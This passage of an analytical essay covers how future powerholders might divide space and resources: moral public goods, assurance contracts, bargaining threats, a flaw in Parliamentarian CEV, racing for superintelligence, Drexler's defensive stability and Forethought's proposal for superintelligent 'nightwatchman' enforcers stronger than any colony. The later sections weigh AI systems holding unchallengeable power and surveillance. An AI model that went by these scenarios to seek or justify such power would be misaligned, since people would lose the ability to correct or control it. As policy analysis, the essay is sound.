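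Stricter rules protect more people but give rulers more reason to refuse the agreement. A dictator who expects to lose power under its terms may prefer to race for control of everything. People who want stricter rules therefore have to weigh that protection against the risk of no agreement, and they may disagree about both.

Even a short list of rules settles some value disputes.

| Rule | What it settles |
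|---|---|
| No attacks across borders | Whether outsiders may rescue victims by force |
| No slavery | Who counts as a person, and whether consent can justify servitude |
| No torture | Which kinds of suffering matter, and in which beings |
| A right to leave | Whether loyalty or obedience can outweigh a wish to go |

A ban on torture could settle the dispute over wild animals, depending on what it covers. The welfarists lose if it covers only what people do to one another, because foxes can go on killing rabbits. If it covers all severe suffering that people could prevent, the conservationists can't keep their valley wild. One compromise would forbid people to cause such suffering but not require them to prevent it. That would protect a forest on Earth, but someone who deliberately stocks an empty planet with foxes and rabbits has arguably caused the rabbits' suffering. Supporters of the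 *AI 2040* rules accept that it may take advanced AI to work out exactly what a ban on torture should cover.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, face the same difficulty in proposing a floor for AI systems. They would require every system to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and let it adapt to local values only above that floor. They accept that this overrides many people's preferences, including those of people who regard bribery as an ordinary way to get things done. They also reject simply negotiating the floor, since people whose values violate it would be among the negotiators. They address the objection that the floor itself reflects a particular culture.

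The groups in a partition can accept some rules without agreeing that anyone's practice is wrong. Suppose two groups each hold half the resources and gain 1 per unit they use. Each uses 5% of its share in a way the other finds abhorrent, and the other loses 20 for every unit used that way. Each group then gains 0.5 and loses 0.025 × 20 = 0.5, for a net of 0. If both leave that 5% unused, each gets 0.475. The rule is a Pareto improvement on an unrestricted partition, and each group can regard it as a trade. No such trade could satisfy a group that cares only about the forbidden practice, because it would lose everything it values.

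This calculation includes only the groups that are negotiating. If the forbidden practice is slavery, the slaves lose more than the offended neighbours do, but the calculation includes their losses only if someone has already counted them as parties. Having no rule would not be neutral, because each owner could then decide which beings are parties and which are property. Even the smallest possible settlement therefore has to specify who counts as a party. The groups could begin with humans and any minds that nearly everyone agrees are like them, and add others as they learn more. But if conservationists have stocked a thousand planets with wild animals before the groups add animals, the conservationists will have far more to lose than they do today.

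## Shared goods that separate holders fail to fund

A partition can leave every holder worse off even if nobody harms anyone or objects to how the others live. Suppose 200 people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with monuments to their own family, but also cares a little about worlds full of happy people, wherever those worlds are. So each owner builds monuments. Yet all 200 might prefer that everyone had built happy worlds instead.

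Happy worlds are a moral public good here, meaning an outcome that many people value a little and that benefits all of them, whoever pays. The AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term in a post called *Moral public goods*. In his example, a kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants, and each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, so he cares a millionth as much about any one peasant. If he gives a peasant a coin, he gains, by his own values, only 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01, of what the coin was worth to him, so he keeps it. But if a tax takes a coin from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble gains 1,000 × 0.01, or ten times what his own coin was worth to him.

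The gain shrinks as the nobles get poorer and the peasants richer. If the king shares the proceeds equally among everyone, the nobles would most prefer an income tax of about 45%, though a 90% tax would still leave them slightly better off than no tax.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all pay to relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who had written that donations could help the poor as well as taxes could.

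Ordinary public goods are sometimes easier to fund than moral ones. Ships need a lighthouse for their own safety, and a harbour can charge the ones that dock there. Nobody can charge for a moral public good this way, because the end of poverty would satisfy everyone who wanted it, wherever they live and whether or not they paid.

### How many people have to join

In Forethought's model, each person's utility is *u* = *x* + *my*, where *x* is what that person spends on private aims, *y* is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and *m* is how much the person values a unit spent on the shared good relative to a unit spent privately. If *N* people each move one unit from private aims to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains *mN*. Each gains at least as much as they lose when *mN* ≥ 1, or *N* ≥ 1/*m*.

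Suppose the galaxy owners value happy worlds at *m* = 0.01.

| Owners who each give one unit | Value each giver gets back | Net result for each giver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | +1 |

All 200 owners gain if everyone gives, but an owner who keeps a unit while the other 199 give ends up with 1 + 1.99 = 2.99 instead of 2. This free-rider problem arises however many others give.

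The possible gain from shared goods matters most to people with linear returns, who get little from other kinds of trade. Two of them can at best double what they have with a hybrid good that satisfies both. As Forethought points out, a hundredfold gain would require one use of resources that was close to ideal for a hundred different value systems. The gain from a shared good, by contrast, grows with every person who joins. If a million owners all contribute and *m* = 0.001, each gets back 1,000 units for every unit they give.

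Nobody knows what *m* would be. Forethought guesses that it lies between one and one millionth, so the benefit of adding powerholders would level off at around a million of them. A much weaker preference would be hard to tell apart from indifference, and people who cared so little about a universal good would probably find a better deal in a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values a unit spent on the nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on a good that everyone shares at 0.0001. Joining a billion nationalists returns 10 million per unit, compared with 1 million for joining all ten billion people, so the money goes to the nation even though more people value the other good.

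### Many owners, few governments

The condition *N* ≥ 1/*m* favours spreading power widely, but it also counts against splitting up government. If the 200 owners belong to one state that can tax them all, each gets back 2 units for every unit paid. If they belong to ten independent states of 20 people, each acting alone, a state's tax returns only 0.2 units to each member, so no state will adopt it.

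In a larger example from Forethought, the world has $100 trillion, and people also have basic needs, on which spending has diminishing returns. Each person values a dollar spent on private aims at 0.025 and a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.000000000005, or one five-billionth as much.

| | Basic needs | Private aims | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
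| Ten billion equal owners, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When ten billion people each pay a dollar toward a shared good, each gets back 0.05, twice what private aims offer. If the same people lived under four equal governments that did not cooperate, each person would get back only 0.0125 from their own government's contribution. That is half what private aims offer, so no government would fund the shared good.

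Under some assumptions, spreading power among people who have no way to act together is worse than leaving it with one person. Suppose there are 10,000 units, and each person values private spending at the square root of the amount spent and each unit of the shared good at 0.05. A single owner spends 100 units privately and gives the other 9,900 to the shared good, because beyond 100 a further private unit is worth less than 0.05. If 200 people have 50 units each and decide alone, they give nothing, because a further private unit is worth about 0.07 to each of them, more than the 0.05 they would get from giving it. If they act together, they give nearly everything.

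Coordination does not help if people give a fixed fraction of their income regardless of what it buys. Forethought thinks this describes many donors today, who rarely give much more after learning that a charity is far more effective than they had believed. Coordination also does not help if people's values have nothing in common, and it is unnecessary if their values have completely converged.

This is a problem for designs like Archipelago, whose common government mainly keeps the peace and protects people's right to leave. To fund shared goods, that government would need a much broader tax than Alexander's charge on people who leave.

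### Taxing everyone

A tax is the simplest remedy. The 200 owners vote on a shared good and a rate, and everyone pays one unit, so nobody can free-ride. But taxes also fall on people who don't want the good. If 20 owners don't care about happy worlds, each of them loses 1 while each of the other 180 gains 1, so the tax isn't a Pareto improvement.

Exempting the 20 would fix this, since the remaining 180 would still get back 1.8 for each unit they contribute. But every owner would then have a reason to claim indifference, because even one who cares would save a whole unit and lose only 0.01. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson concluded from this incentive in 1954 that no decentralised price system could supply public goods in the right amounts.

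### Pledges that bind only if others join

An assurance contract is a pledge to contribute only if enough other people do too. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) explains it with the example of a town that needs a dike. A resident who works on the dike alone wastes effort worth 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. Residents may therefore stay at home because they fear that too few others will come, or because they hope that enough will come without them.

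If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers have gathered, nobody risks wasted effort, but a resident who stays home still gets 950 when the others build. Requiring every resident to take part removes the temptation to free-ride, because anyone who stays home stops the dike from being built and gets nothing. But one stubborn or forgetful resident can then leave the whole town open to flooding.

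A lower threshold brings back the free-rider problem. Forethought models 1,000 people with *m* = 0.01 and a pledge of one unit each that takes effect if 900 sign. Success is worth 9 units to each person, or 8 after paying. A signature changes the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign. If more sign, the signer pays for something that would have happened anyway, and if fewer sign, the signature achieves nothing. In one equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5% and the pledge succeeds about a third of the time. In another, nobody signs.

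Even huge gains may not be enough to make the pledge succeed. With 100 million people and *m* = 0.001, it succeeds 99% of the time. If *m* is 0.00001, it almost never succeeds, although each signer would pay 1 and get back 900.

### Paying people when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, adds a bonus for people who sign a pledge that fails. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes Tabarrok's simplest case, in which a good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur asks all ten to pay $80 and promises each signer $5 if anyone refuses. Signing earns a person $5 if someone else refuses and a net $20 if everyone else signs, while refusing earns nothing in either case. Signing is therefore best whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

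This result depends on the contract requiring everyone to sign. If nine people paying $89 each are enough, everyone would prefer to be the tenth, who pays nothing. Forethought objects that the bonus doesn't reduce this temptation, because it is paid only if the contract fails, and free riders hope the contract will succeed.

The entrepreneur's knowledge of what people want also matters. Tabarrok considers people whose valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The entrepreneur does best to require signatures from about half of them, and the contract then succeeds half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that under these assumptions the money raised grows only with the square root of the number of people. An entrepreneur could expect to raise about 4% of the good's total value from 100 people and 0.4% from 10,000. This makes the contracts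 less promising for moral public goods, which need many contributors.

Laboratory results are better for small groups. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten people two minutes to fund projects that cost 300 and were worth 600 to the group on average. Some campaigns offered a 20% bonus on early pledges if the project failed. According to Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), about 30% of projects succeeded without bonuses and 50–60% with them. The higher success rate more than covered the cost of the bonuses. Still, over 40% of projects failed, although every project was worth far more than it cost.

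*Scaling laws* suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting what each person would pay. Forethought describes a new way to free-ride on such predictions. Someone who expects an offer could change their values so that they no longer care about the good. The organiser would then predict a refusal and leave them out, and the others would pay for the good that person used to want. But everyone has the same incentive, so the deal may collapse. The organiser could commit in advance to include everyone who ever cared about the good. This would require a reliable record of people's past values, and people might try to change theirs before the organiser made the commitment.

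Forethought also discusses a remedy that needs no contract, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Some people treat their own choice as evidence of what similar minds will choose in places they can never contact. For them, giving a unit suggests that many of those minds give too. They can't expect to free-ride, because keeping the unit would suggest that the others keep theirs. This could lead even a dictator to fund shared goods, but only one who accepts a disputed theory of rational choice and believes that many such minds exist.

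### Giving with and without punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested voluntary giving with 112 students in Zurich. In each round, each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member. In Forethought's terms, *m* was 0.4 and *N* was 4, so giving made the group richer but cost the giver 0.6 per token. If everyone gave everything, each would earn 32 instead of 20.

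The students played ten rounds in which they could only give, and ten in which they could also see what each group member had given and pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups kept the same members throughout, while others changed every round.

| Average gift in the final round, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
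|---|---|---|
| Same group every round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Students punished free riders even when they were unlikely to meet them again, and the less someone gave compared with the rest of the group, the more they were punished. Punishment was wasteful at first because it cost both sides money, but by the last round, earnings were about 20% higher than without punishment in the fixed groups and 10% higher in the changing ones.

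Giving can collapse even if few people are entirely selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that many people want to give somewhat less than others do. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, giving falls by half in seven rounds.

The experiment shows that a small group can sustain a shared good without a government, but its members could see exactly what everyone had given and punish each other immediately. The owner of a distant galaxy could conceal what they build there, and Forethought doubts that social pressure works well in communities of more than a few thousand people. It prefers a tax for larger groups, but it is unclear who could collect one across such distances.

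### People who stop valuing the shared good

Suppose all 200 owners value happy worlds and unanimously adopt a yearly tax of one unit. Each pays 1 and gets back 2, so the tax is a Pareto improvement over having no tax. A century later, 20 of them have stopped caring about happy worlds. They still pay 1 but get back nothing, so the tax is no longer a Pareto improvement over having no tax. But repeal isn't a Pareto improvement over the tax already in force either, because the other 180 would each lose 1. Even if only the 20 were exempted, each of the others would lose 0.2.

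One could answer that the founders accepted this risk. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a dissenter, the expected gain was 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so all of them had reason to agree. This argument resembles Buchanan and Tullock's case for agreeing in advance to be outvoted. It is a fair reply to founders who change their minds, but not to their children, who did not accept the risk.

The owners could exempt dissenters, and the tax would still benefit those who pay as long as there are more than 100 of them. To discourage people from faking dissent, the owners could require dissenters to pay the same amount towards some other shared good. But if only the 20 dissenters value that good, also at 0.01, each gets back 0.2 for every unit they pay and is still worse off than with no tax.

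An exemption helps even less if dissenters come to abhor what the tax pays for. Suppose conservationists tax themselves to cover lifeless planets with forests and wild animals, and one of their daughters becomes a welfarist. She can stop paying, but the animals will go on suffering. The founders could make the tax expire unless people renew it. If renewal must be unanimous, she can stop the planting of new forests, but so can anyone holding out for a payment. If a majority is enough, the tax no longer has to pass the Pareto test, and the others can outvote her every time.

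## Threats, conquest and a common enforcer

In most of the cases so far, a party that rejects a deal goes its own way. It could instead commit to doing harm unless the others accept its terms. Suppose A and B can share 100 if they agree and would get 40 each without a deal. Agreement creates a gain of 20, and if they split it equally, each ends up with 50. Now suppose A can commit to harming B if the talks fail, which would leave A with 38 and B with 10. The gain from agreeing rises to 52, so an equal split of the gain gives A 38 + 26 = 64 and B 10 + 26 = 36.

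A gets an extra 14 without carrying out its threat, because B gives in. B gets 36, which is less than the 40 it would have had with no deal and no threat. The deal is a Pareto improvement on the no-deal outcome that A created by making the threat, but not on the no-deal outcome that existed before the threat.

### How threats change a bargain

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory of bargaining to cases like this. Each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and then they bargain from there. If they can transfer value freely, A's share is half the total plus half the difference between the no-deal payoffs, or 50 + (38 − 10)/2 = 64. So A gains from any threat that would hurt B more than A. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that Nash proved there is exactly one threat outcome in his two-player game, and that the resulting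 bargain can leave a player worse off than an equilibrium without a bargain.

If B can make the same threat, both would get 8 without a deal, and splitting the gain from a deal equally again gives each 50. The threats therefore make no difference as long as the parties reach a deal. But suppose talks break down one time in ten for some unrelated reason. Without threats, each party loses 10 in a breakdown, an expected loss of 1. With threats, each loses 42, an expected loss of 4.2. Both would then gain from a ban on threats. If only A can threaten, A would lose its extra 14 under a ban, so it has no reason to accept one.

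B can also refuse A's demand. If A knew in advance that B would never give in, A would gain nothing by threatening it. But if A commits to carrying out the threat and B commits to refusing before either learns of the other's commitment, A will carry it out and both will be worse off.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill worry that such failures could destroy much of the future's value. In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

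Executed threats could do great damage even if they were rare. Suppose 99% of resources produce a value of 1 per unit and the other 1% goes into carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats produces −100, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the future is slightly worse than nothing. If each produces only −1, the total is 0.98. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to moral views on which bad things outweigh good ones, and to the possibility that terrible things take fewer resources to make. They also note that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries a threat out. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth. Little public work exists, partly because researchers fear that writing about threats will encourage people to make them.

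Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. Such a system would also have to distinguish threats from honest plans. If welfarists pay conservationists not to stock an empty planet with foxes and rabbits, the deal is an ordinary trade when the conservationists actually want the animals there, but extortion when they announced the plan only because they expected a payment. To tell the difference, a judge would need to know what the conservationists would have done if the welfarists had no money.

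### Negotiators who sincerely want to do harm

A ban on threats would not stop someone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that one AI design, a version of coherent extrapolated volition called Parliamentarian CEV, gives such people extra power. It gives every person a delegate who knows what that person would want after extrapolation, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. They must negotiate as though a lottery would pick one delegate's vote to decide everything, although the AI never holds the lottery.

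The imaginary lottery protects minorities. Without it, a united 51% could have the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, even if the majority cared only slightly about doing so. The lottery makes the majority bargain, because any minority might win the draw. But it also helps Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates treat his vote as a real chance of disaster, so they offer him concessions to vote for something else, and the worse the harm he wants, the more they will concede.

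Yudkowsky, who proposed this version of CEV, accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. In his example, 1% of people want to create a Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the other 99% all want the same Heaven and value it at 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. They would therefore rather let the 1% use every resource in some harmless way, an outcome worth 0 to them. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this lottery as the no-deal outcome.

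One suggested fix would let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. Cederborg answers that none would exist, because with billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, makes someone worse off. For example, a person who thinks heretics must be punished is worse off if the AI spares them. This assumes that such people would still want the punishment after extrapolation, which Yudkowsky's original proposal leaves open.

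In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or the person approves of the AI considering it. This resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malice and has the same weakness, since an inquisitor may sincerely believe that punishment will save a heretic's soul.

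A reader of Cederborg's 2025 post replied that developers will probably build AI that follows instructions long before anyone builds AI to carry out humanity's wishes. Cederborg answered that the flaw would still matter, because people could use the first kind of AI to build the second later.

Dividing resources does not remove the problem either. Suppose the 1% who want Hell receive 1% of the galaxies and fill them with simulated copies of their enemies in torment. If the other 99% still regard each unit used this way as 100 times as bad as a unit of their own is good, their total is again −0.01. They might give up nearly everything they own to stop it. A partition can avoid this only if it forbids such uses and someone can enforce the ban.

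### When a stronger party cannot promise restraint

Parties who wish each other no harm may still fight. Baliga and Sjostrom, in a review of research on bargaining and war, quote the observation that war is usually worse for both sides than a payment from the expected loser to the expected winner. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states don't reach such settlements. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and gains by exaggerating both. The other is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal.

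Suppose A and B hold 50 each. The winner of a war would take all 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and each has an even chance of winning. War has an expected value of 50 − 10 = 40 for each, so they keep the peace. But A is growing faster, and in twenty years it will have an 80% chance of winning. War will then be worth 70 to A and 10 to B. A promises to keep the equal split, but B can see that A will be able to get 70 by breaking its promise, which would leave B with at most 30. B does better by attacking now, which gives it an expected 40.

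Both would be better off with a permanent equal split, and A may sincerely promise one today, but nobody can hold A to that promise once A is strong. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 60%, war would be worth 50 to A and the promise would hold. The danger comes from changes in power that are large compared with the cost of fighting and too fast for the parties to adjust their deal.

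*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence. A state about to win such a race could soon take whatever it liked, and rivals who expect this have a reason to attack first.

The same difficulty arises when parties are dividing a source of power. In the Munich crisis of 1938, the powers were bargaining over Czechoslovakia, and whoever controlled it would be stronger in the next negotiation. Galaxies are also a source of power. If two groups receive equal shares, and one fills its share with industry while the other leaves forests standing, the first may be able to conquer the second a million years later.

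### Drexler's defences

Drexler's answer is to make conquest fail. He calls a situation defensively stable if each side can defeat an attack and can check that the others are not preparing one. If B's defences kept A's chance of winning at or below 60%, A would gain nothing by breaking its promise, so the promise would hold whatever A's intentions.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler illustrates the choice between seeking stability and seeking domination. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff and then B's.

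| | B seeks stability | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks stability | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | Unknown, perhaps ±100 each |

Drexler argues that informed and mutually confident states would choose stability. On these numbers alone, however, A gets 100 instead of 95 by seeking domination while B holds back, so effective defences would have to change the payoffs. If a failed bid for domination is worth 0 to the party that makes it, A would prefer stability unless it had more than a 95% chance of overcoming B's defences. Even imperfect defences could therefore deter A. Drexler concedes that his numbers reflect material welfare and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or regaining sacred land. A party that values these highly might attempt domination with a much lower chance of success.

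Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states are safest when defence is stronger than attack and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects AI to help with both by designing defensive systems quickly, producing them in huge numbers and verifying what they can do. Arms makers could use their existing factories and expertise to build defences, which would make the change easier to accept than disarmament. He also wants a state that recognises this option to press its rival to adopt it, preferably by warning of the dangers of an arms race rather than threatening punishment.

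States would use what Drexler calls structured transparency to check on one another without exposing every secret. An AI inspector might examine a factory and report only whether it makes missiles. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists ways to limit such inspections, including automatic redaction, filters on the questions inspectors may ask, fixed periods of access, and permissions that require several parties to agree. If these methods work, they reduce the private information that Fearon identified as a cause of war, while the defences reduce what a party can gain by breaking its word.

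All this assumes that people can reliably steer very capable AI, that they build the defences before anyone gains a decisive lead, and that defence can beat attack. Drexler offers as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", and suggests that AI could prevent an engineered pandemic by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere. But getting monitors into position everywhere is a large part of the problem, and Drexler acknowledges that the idea brings dystopias to mind. Some defences are also hard to tell from preparations for attack, since a perfect missile shield, for example, would let its owner strike without fear of retaliation.

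Strong defences would make another problem worse. If nobody can conquer a galaxy, nobody can rescue the people whom its rulers torture.

### The race to claim space

Defences protect what people already hold, but most of the reachable universe has no owner yet. If anyone may keep whatever they reach first, groups have a reason to use extra resources to travel faster. Suppose two groups send probes to an empty galaxy 2.5 million light-years away. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about 23,000 years before one at 99%, but needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. If only one group uses the extra energy, it gains the galaxy, but if both do, they arrive together and have wasted that energy.

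Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) calls this "burning the cosmic commons". Forethought does not know how bad the waste would be, because nobody knows how much of a star's energy a group could quickly turn into speed or extra probes. In the worst case, the race would use up much of space's resources and favour groups that care only about acquiring more.

The parties could assign every galaxy an owner before anyone leaves. A group could still ignore its assignment and take someone else's galaxy, and the rightful owner might arrive to find it settled and defended.

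### Why punishment comes too late

On Earth, governments deter crime mainly by punishing it afterwards. Forethought argues that this cannot work between galaxies, because news of a conquest may take millions of years to arrive and a fleet sent in response would take at least as long. Punishment is also a public good that perhaps nobody would provide, since each galaxy's inhabitants would prefer that another galaxy send the fleet. In a footnote, Forethought reports Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century.

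Trade suffers too. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to make hedonium, and Andy in Andromeda agrees to run copies of Earl in return. Computers running hedonium may look the same from the outside as computers running Earl, so Earl may never be able to check whether Andy has kept the deal. If Earl does learn that Andy has cheated, Andy will already have had about two million years of hedonium without giving what he promised in return.

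Some acts would leave nobody to punish whoever committed them. Physicists have speculated that the vacuum of space is not in its lowest-energy state, and that a disturbance could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder, who estimates about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger this deliberately.

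Misconduct that is very unlikely in any one settlement becomes probable across enough of them. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing rulers who created suffering on an astronomical scale, about 20 galaxies would produce such rulers. Forethought notes that this reasoning does not apply to vacuum decay if physics rules it out, because then the chance is zero everywhere.

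### A nightwatchman in every colony

Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, so that an enforcer is present where a crime would happen. It calls this AI a nightwatchman, after Nozick's name for a state that only keeps the peace and protects property. The supplement to *AI 2040* had mentioned the idea in passing. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal, reports that Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering something similar in 2022.

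A nightwatchman must always be stronger than everyone else in its colony combined. It would monitor industrial growth and ensure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against racing. It would also enforce a universal code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

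People in different star systems could choose to have their nightwatchmen enforce a contract. Andy's nightwatchman would check that he was running copies of Earl, and would not let him stop. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for shared goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters.

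This would solve Fearon's commitment problem for the acts the code covers. A colony that grew a thousand times richer than its neighbour still could not attack it, because the colony would never become stronger than its own nightwatchman. Nor could Alice credibly threaten to torture animals on an astronomical scale. Smaller harms would remain legal unless the code listed them. The three rules do not include a right to leave, so a colony could refuse to let ten thousand dissidents go.

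The nightwatchmen must travel with the first dangerous probes, because a rogue colony with a head start might outrun or overpower any sent later. Slow probes, and probes that can't reproduce themselves, could safely leave without a nightwatchman as long as they carried nothing able to threaten the universe. Since nobody yet knows exactly which probes would be safe, Forethought suggests postponing expansion until people understand the physical dangers and have had time to settle the code.

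### Changing the rules

Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the code, for example if everyone voted for a new prohibition or someone discovered another way to destroy the universe. It expects few updates of the second kind, because scientists should have found the main dangers before the probes leave.

Voting would be very slow. If people in the Milky Way proposed a rule, the proposal would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the returning votes and the final result would each take just as long. The rule would take effect there after at least 7.5 million years. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving messages, and their nightwatchmen will have to keep the last version of the rules they received.

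Forethought leaves open who may vote and how. A code that is hard to change preserves its founders' mistakes, but rogue groups could rewrite one that is easy to change, perhaps by forging an update or creating billions of voters.

### The costs that Forethought admits

The most serious drawback is lock-in, where an early decision can't be reversed. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government could make its laws permanent. The code may block moral progress if it forbids too much, and people will find ways to do terrible things within it if it forbids too little. Forethought replies that alternatives such as one AI making every important decision, or a wave of probes turning everything into hedonium, give up more. Sending colonists out with no enforcer can't be undone either, because nobody could catch them all later.

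A reader of Forethought's essay proposed learning from experience before anyone settles distant stars. People would receive ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then receive ten times as much again. They could take about seven more such steps before each person held a full share of the Sun's output. This would reveal many ordinary failures of government, but not those caused by delays of millions of years.

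The nightwatchmen could also share a defect. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail. If the colonies use 100 independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one design is flawed. Using many designs is still better if a flaw ruins only the colonies that have it, since 1% of colonies are lost on average and losing all of them is almost impossible. It is much worse if a single rogue colony can destroy the universe, for example by triggering vacuum decay. The best amount of variety therefore depends on whether such destruction is possible, which nobody knows.

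Forethought defines perfect reliability as an expected number of failures, over all colonies and all time, far below one. With one nightwatchman in each of 20 billion galaxies, keeping that number to 0.01 would require each to have less than a one-in-two-trillion chance of ever failing. Forethought wants one in every inhabited star system, which makes the requirement even stricter. It hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software will achieve this, though a proof that software follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are right.

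Forethought accepts that surveillance would be extensive and would make the future worse for some people. A nightwatchman might need to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system to detect superweapons, spacecraft and attempts to disable the nightwatchman itself. The code could allow looser checks for minor matters such as tax evasion, where a few violations would not be catastrophic. But preventing torture probably requires more intrusion than preventing weapons, because the nightwatchman would have to examine what digital minds experience.

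The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Forethought thinks most lives might come after that point, in which case few people would ever live under surveillance. But those later people would have no protection from rulers who wanted to torture them.

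Forethought would not trust any present government with this power, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find political dissidents. It supports the proposal because it hopes engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI will enforce the narrow code and nothing else. It says it would probably oppose the proposal without such guarantees.

### An institution nobody can leave

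People may be able to leave a community whose rules they dislike, but nobody can move away from the nightwatchmen, because every settled star system has one. People therefore need to agree on the code more than they need to agree on how any single community lives. They divided the galaxies to avoid having to reach that kind of agreement.

They must also negotiate the code before any nightwatchman exists to stop threats. Suppose the conservationists can launch probes years before the welfarists. They could offer to wait if the ban on astronomical suffering excludes wild animals, and threaten to leave at once, with no enforcer on board, if it doesn't. The welfarists might accept, since an enforcer that ignores foxes and rabbits would still prevent conquest and the torture of people. Every nightwatchman would then protect the conservationists' right to fill their planets with predators, and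 the welfarists could not reopen the question without the conservationists' consent.

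## What past settlements show

Nobody has built a nightwatchman, but people have lived for generations under agreements that neither side could reopen alone. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories, made two such agreements after wars over religion. Catholics and Lutherans disagreed partly about facts, such as what God had commanded. But neither side accepted the other's way of establishing those facts, so in practice they had a value dispute.

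### Two confessions at Augsburg

In 1555 the Holy Roman Empire's princes, bishops and free cities negotiated at Augsburg after two wars in under ten years. They postponed deciding which church was right. In a passage that RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* reproduces, they explain that a theological agreement would take a long time and that more wars were likely.

*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, from German History in Documents and Images, divided authority over religion by territory. Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his lands, and no prince could attack another over that choice or try to convert another's subjects. Subjects who disagreed with their ruler had an early but expensive exit right. They could sell their property and leave with their families once they had paid their back taxes and bought their way out of any serfdom. Cities where people already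 practiced both faiths had to keep both.

The Peace of Augsburg covered only Catholicism and Lutheranism. In the 1560s the Elector Palatine, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor, adopted Calvinism, which the peace did not clearly protect.

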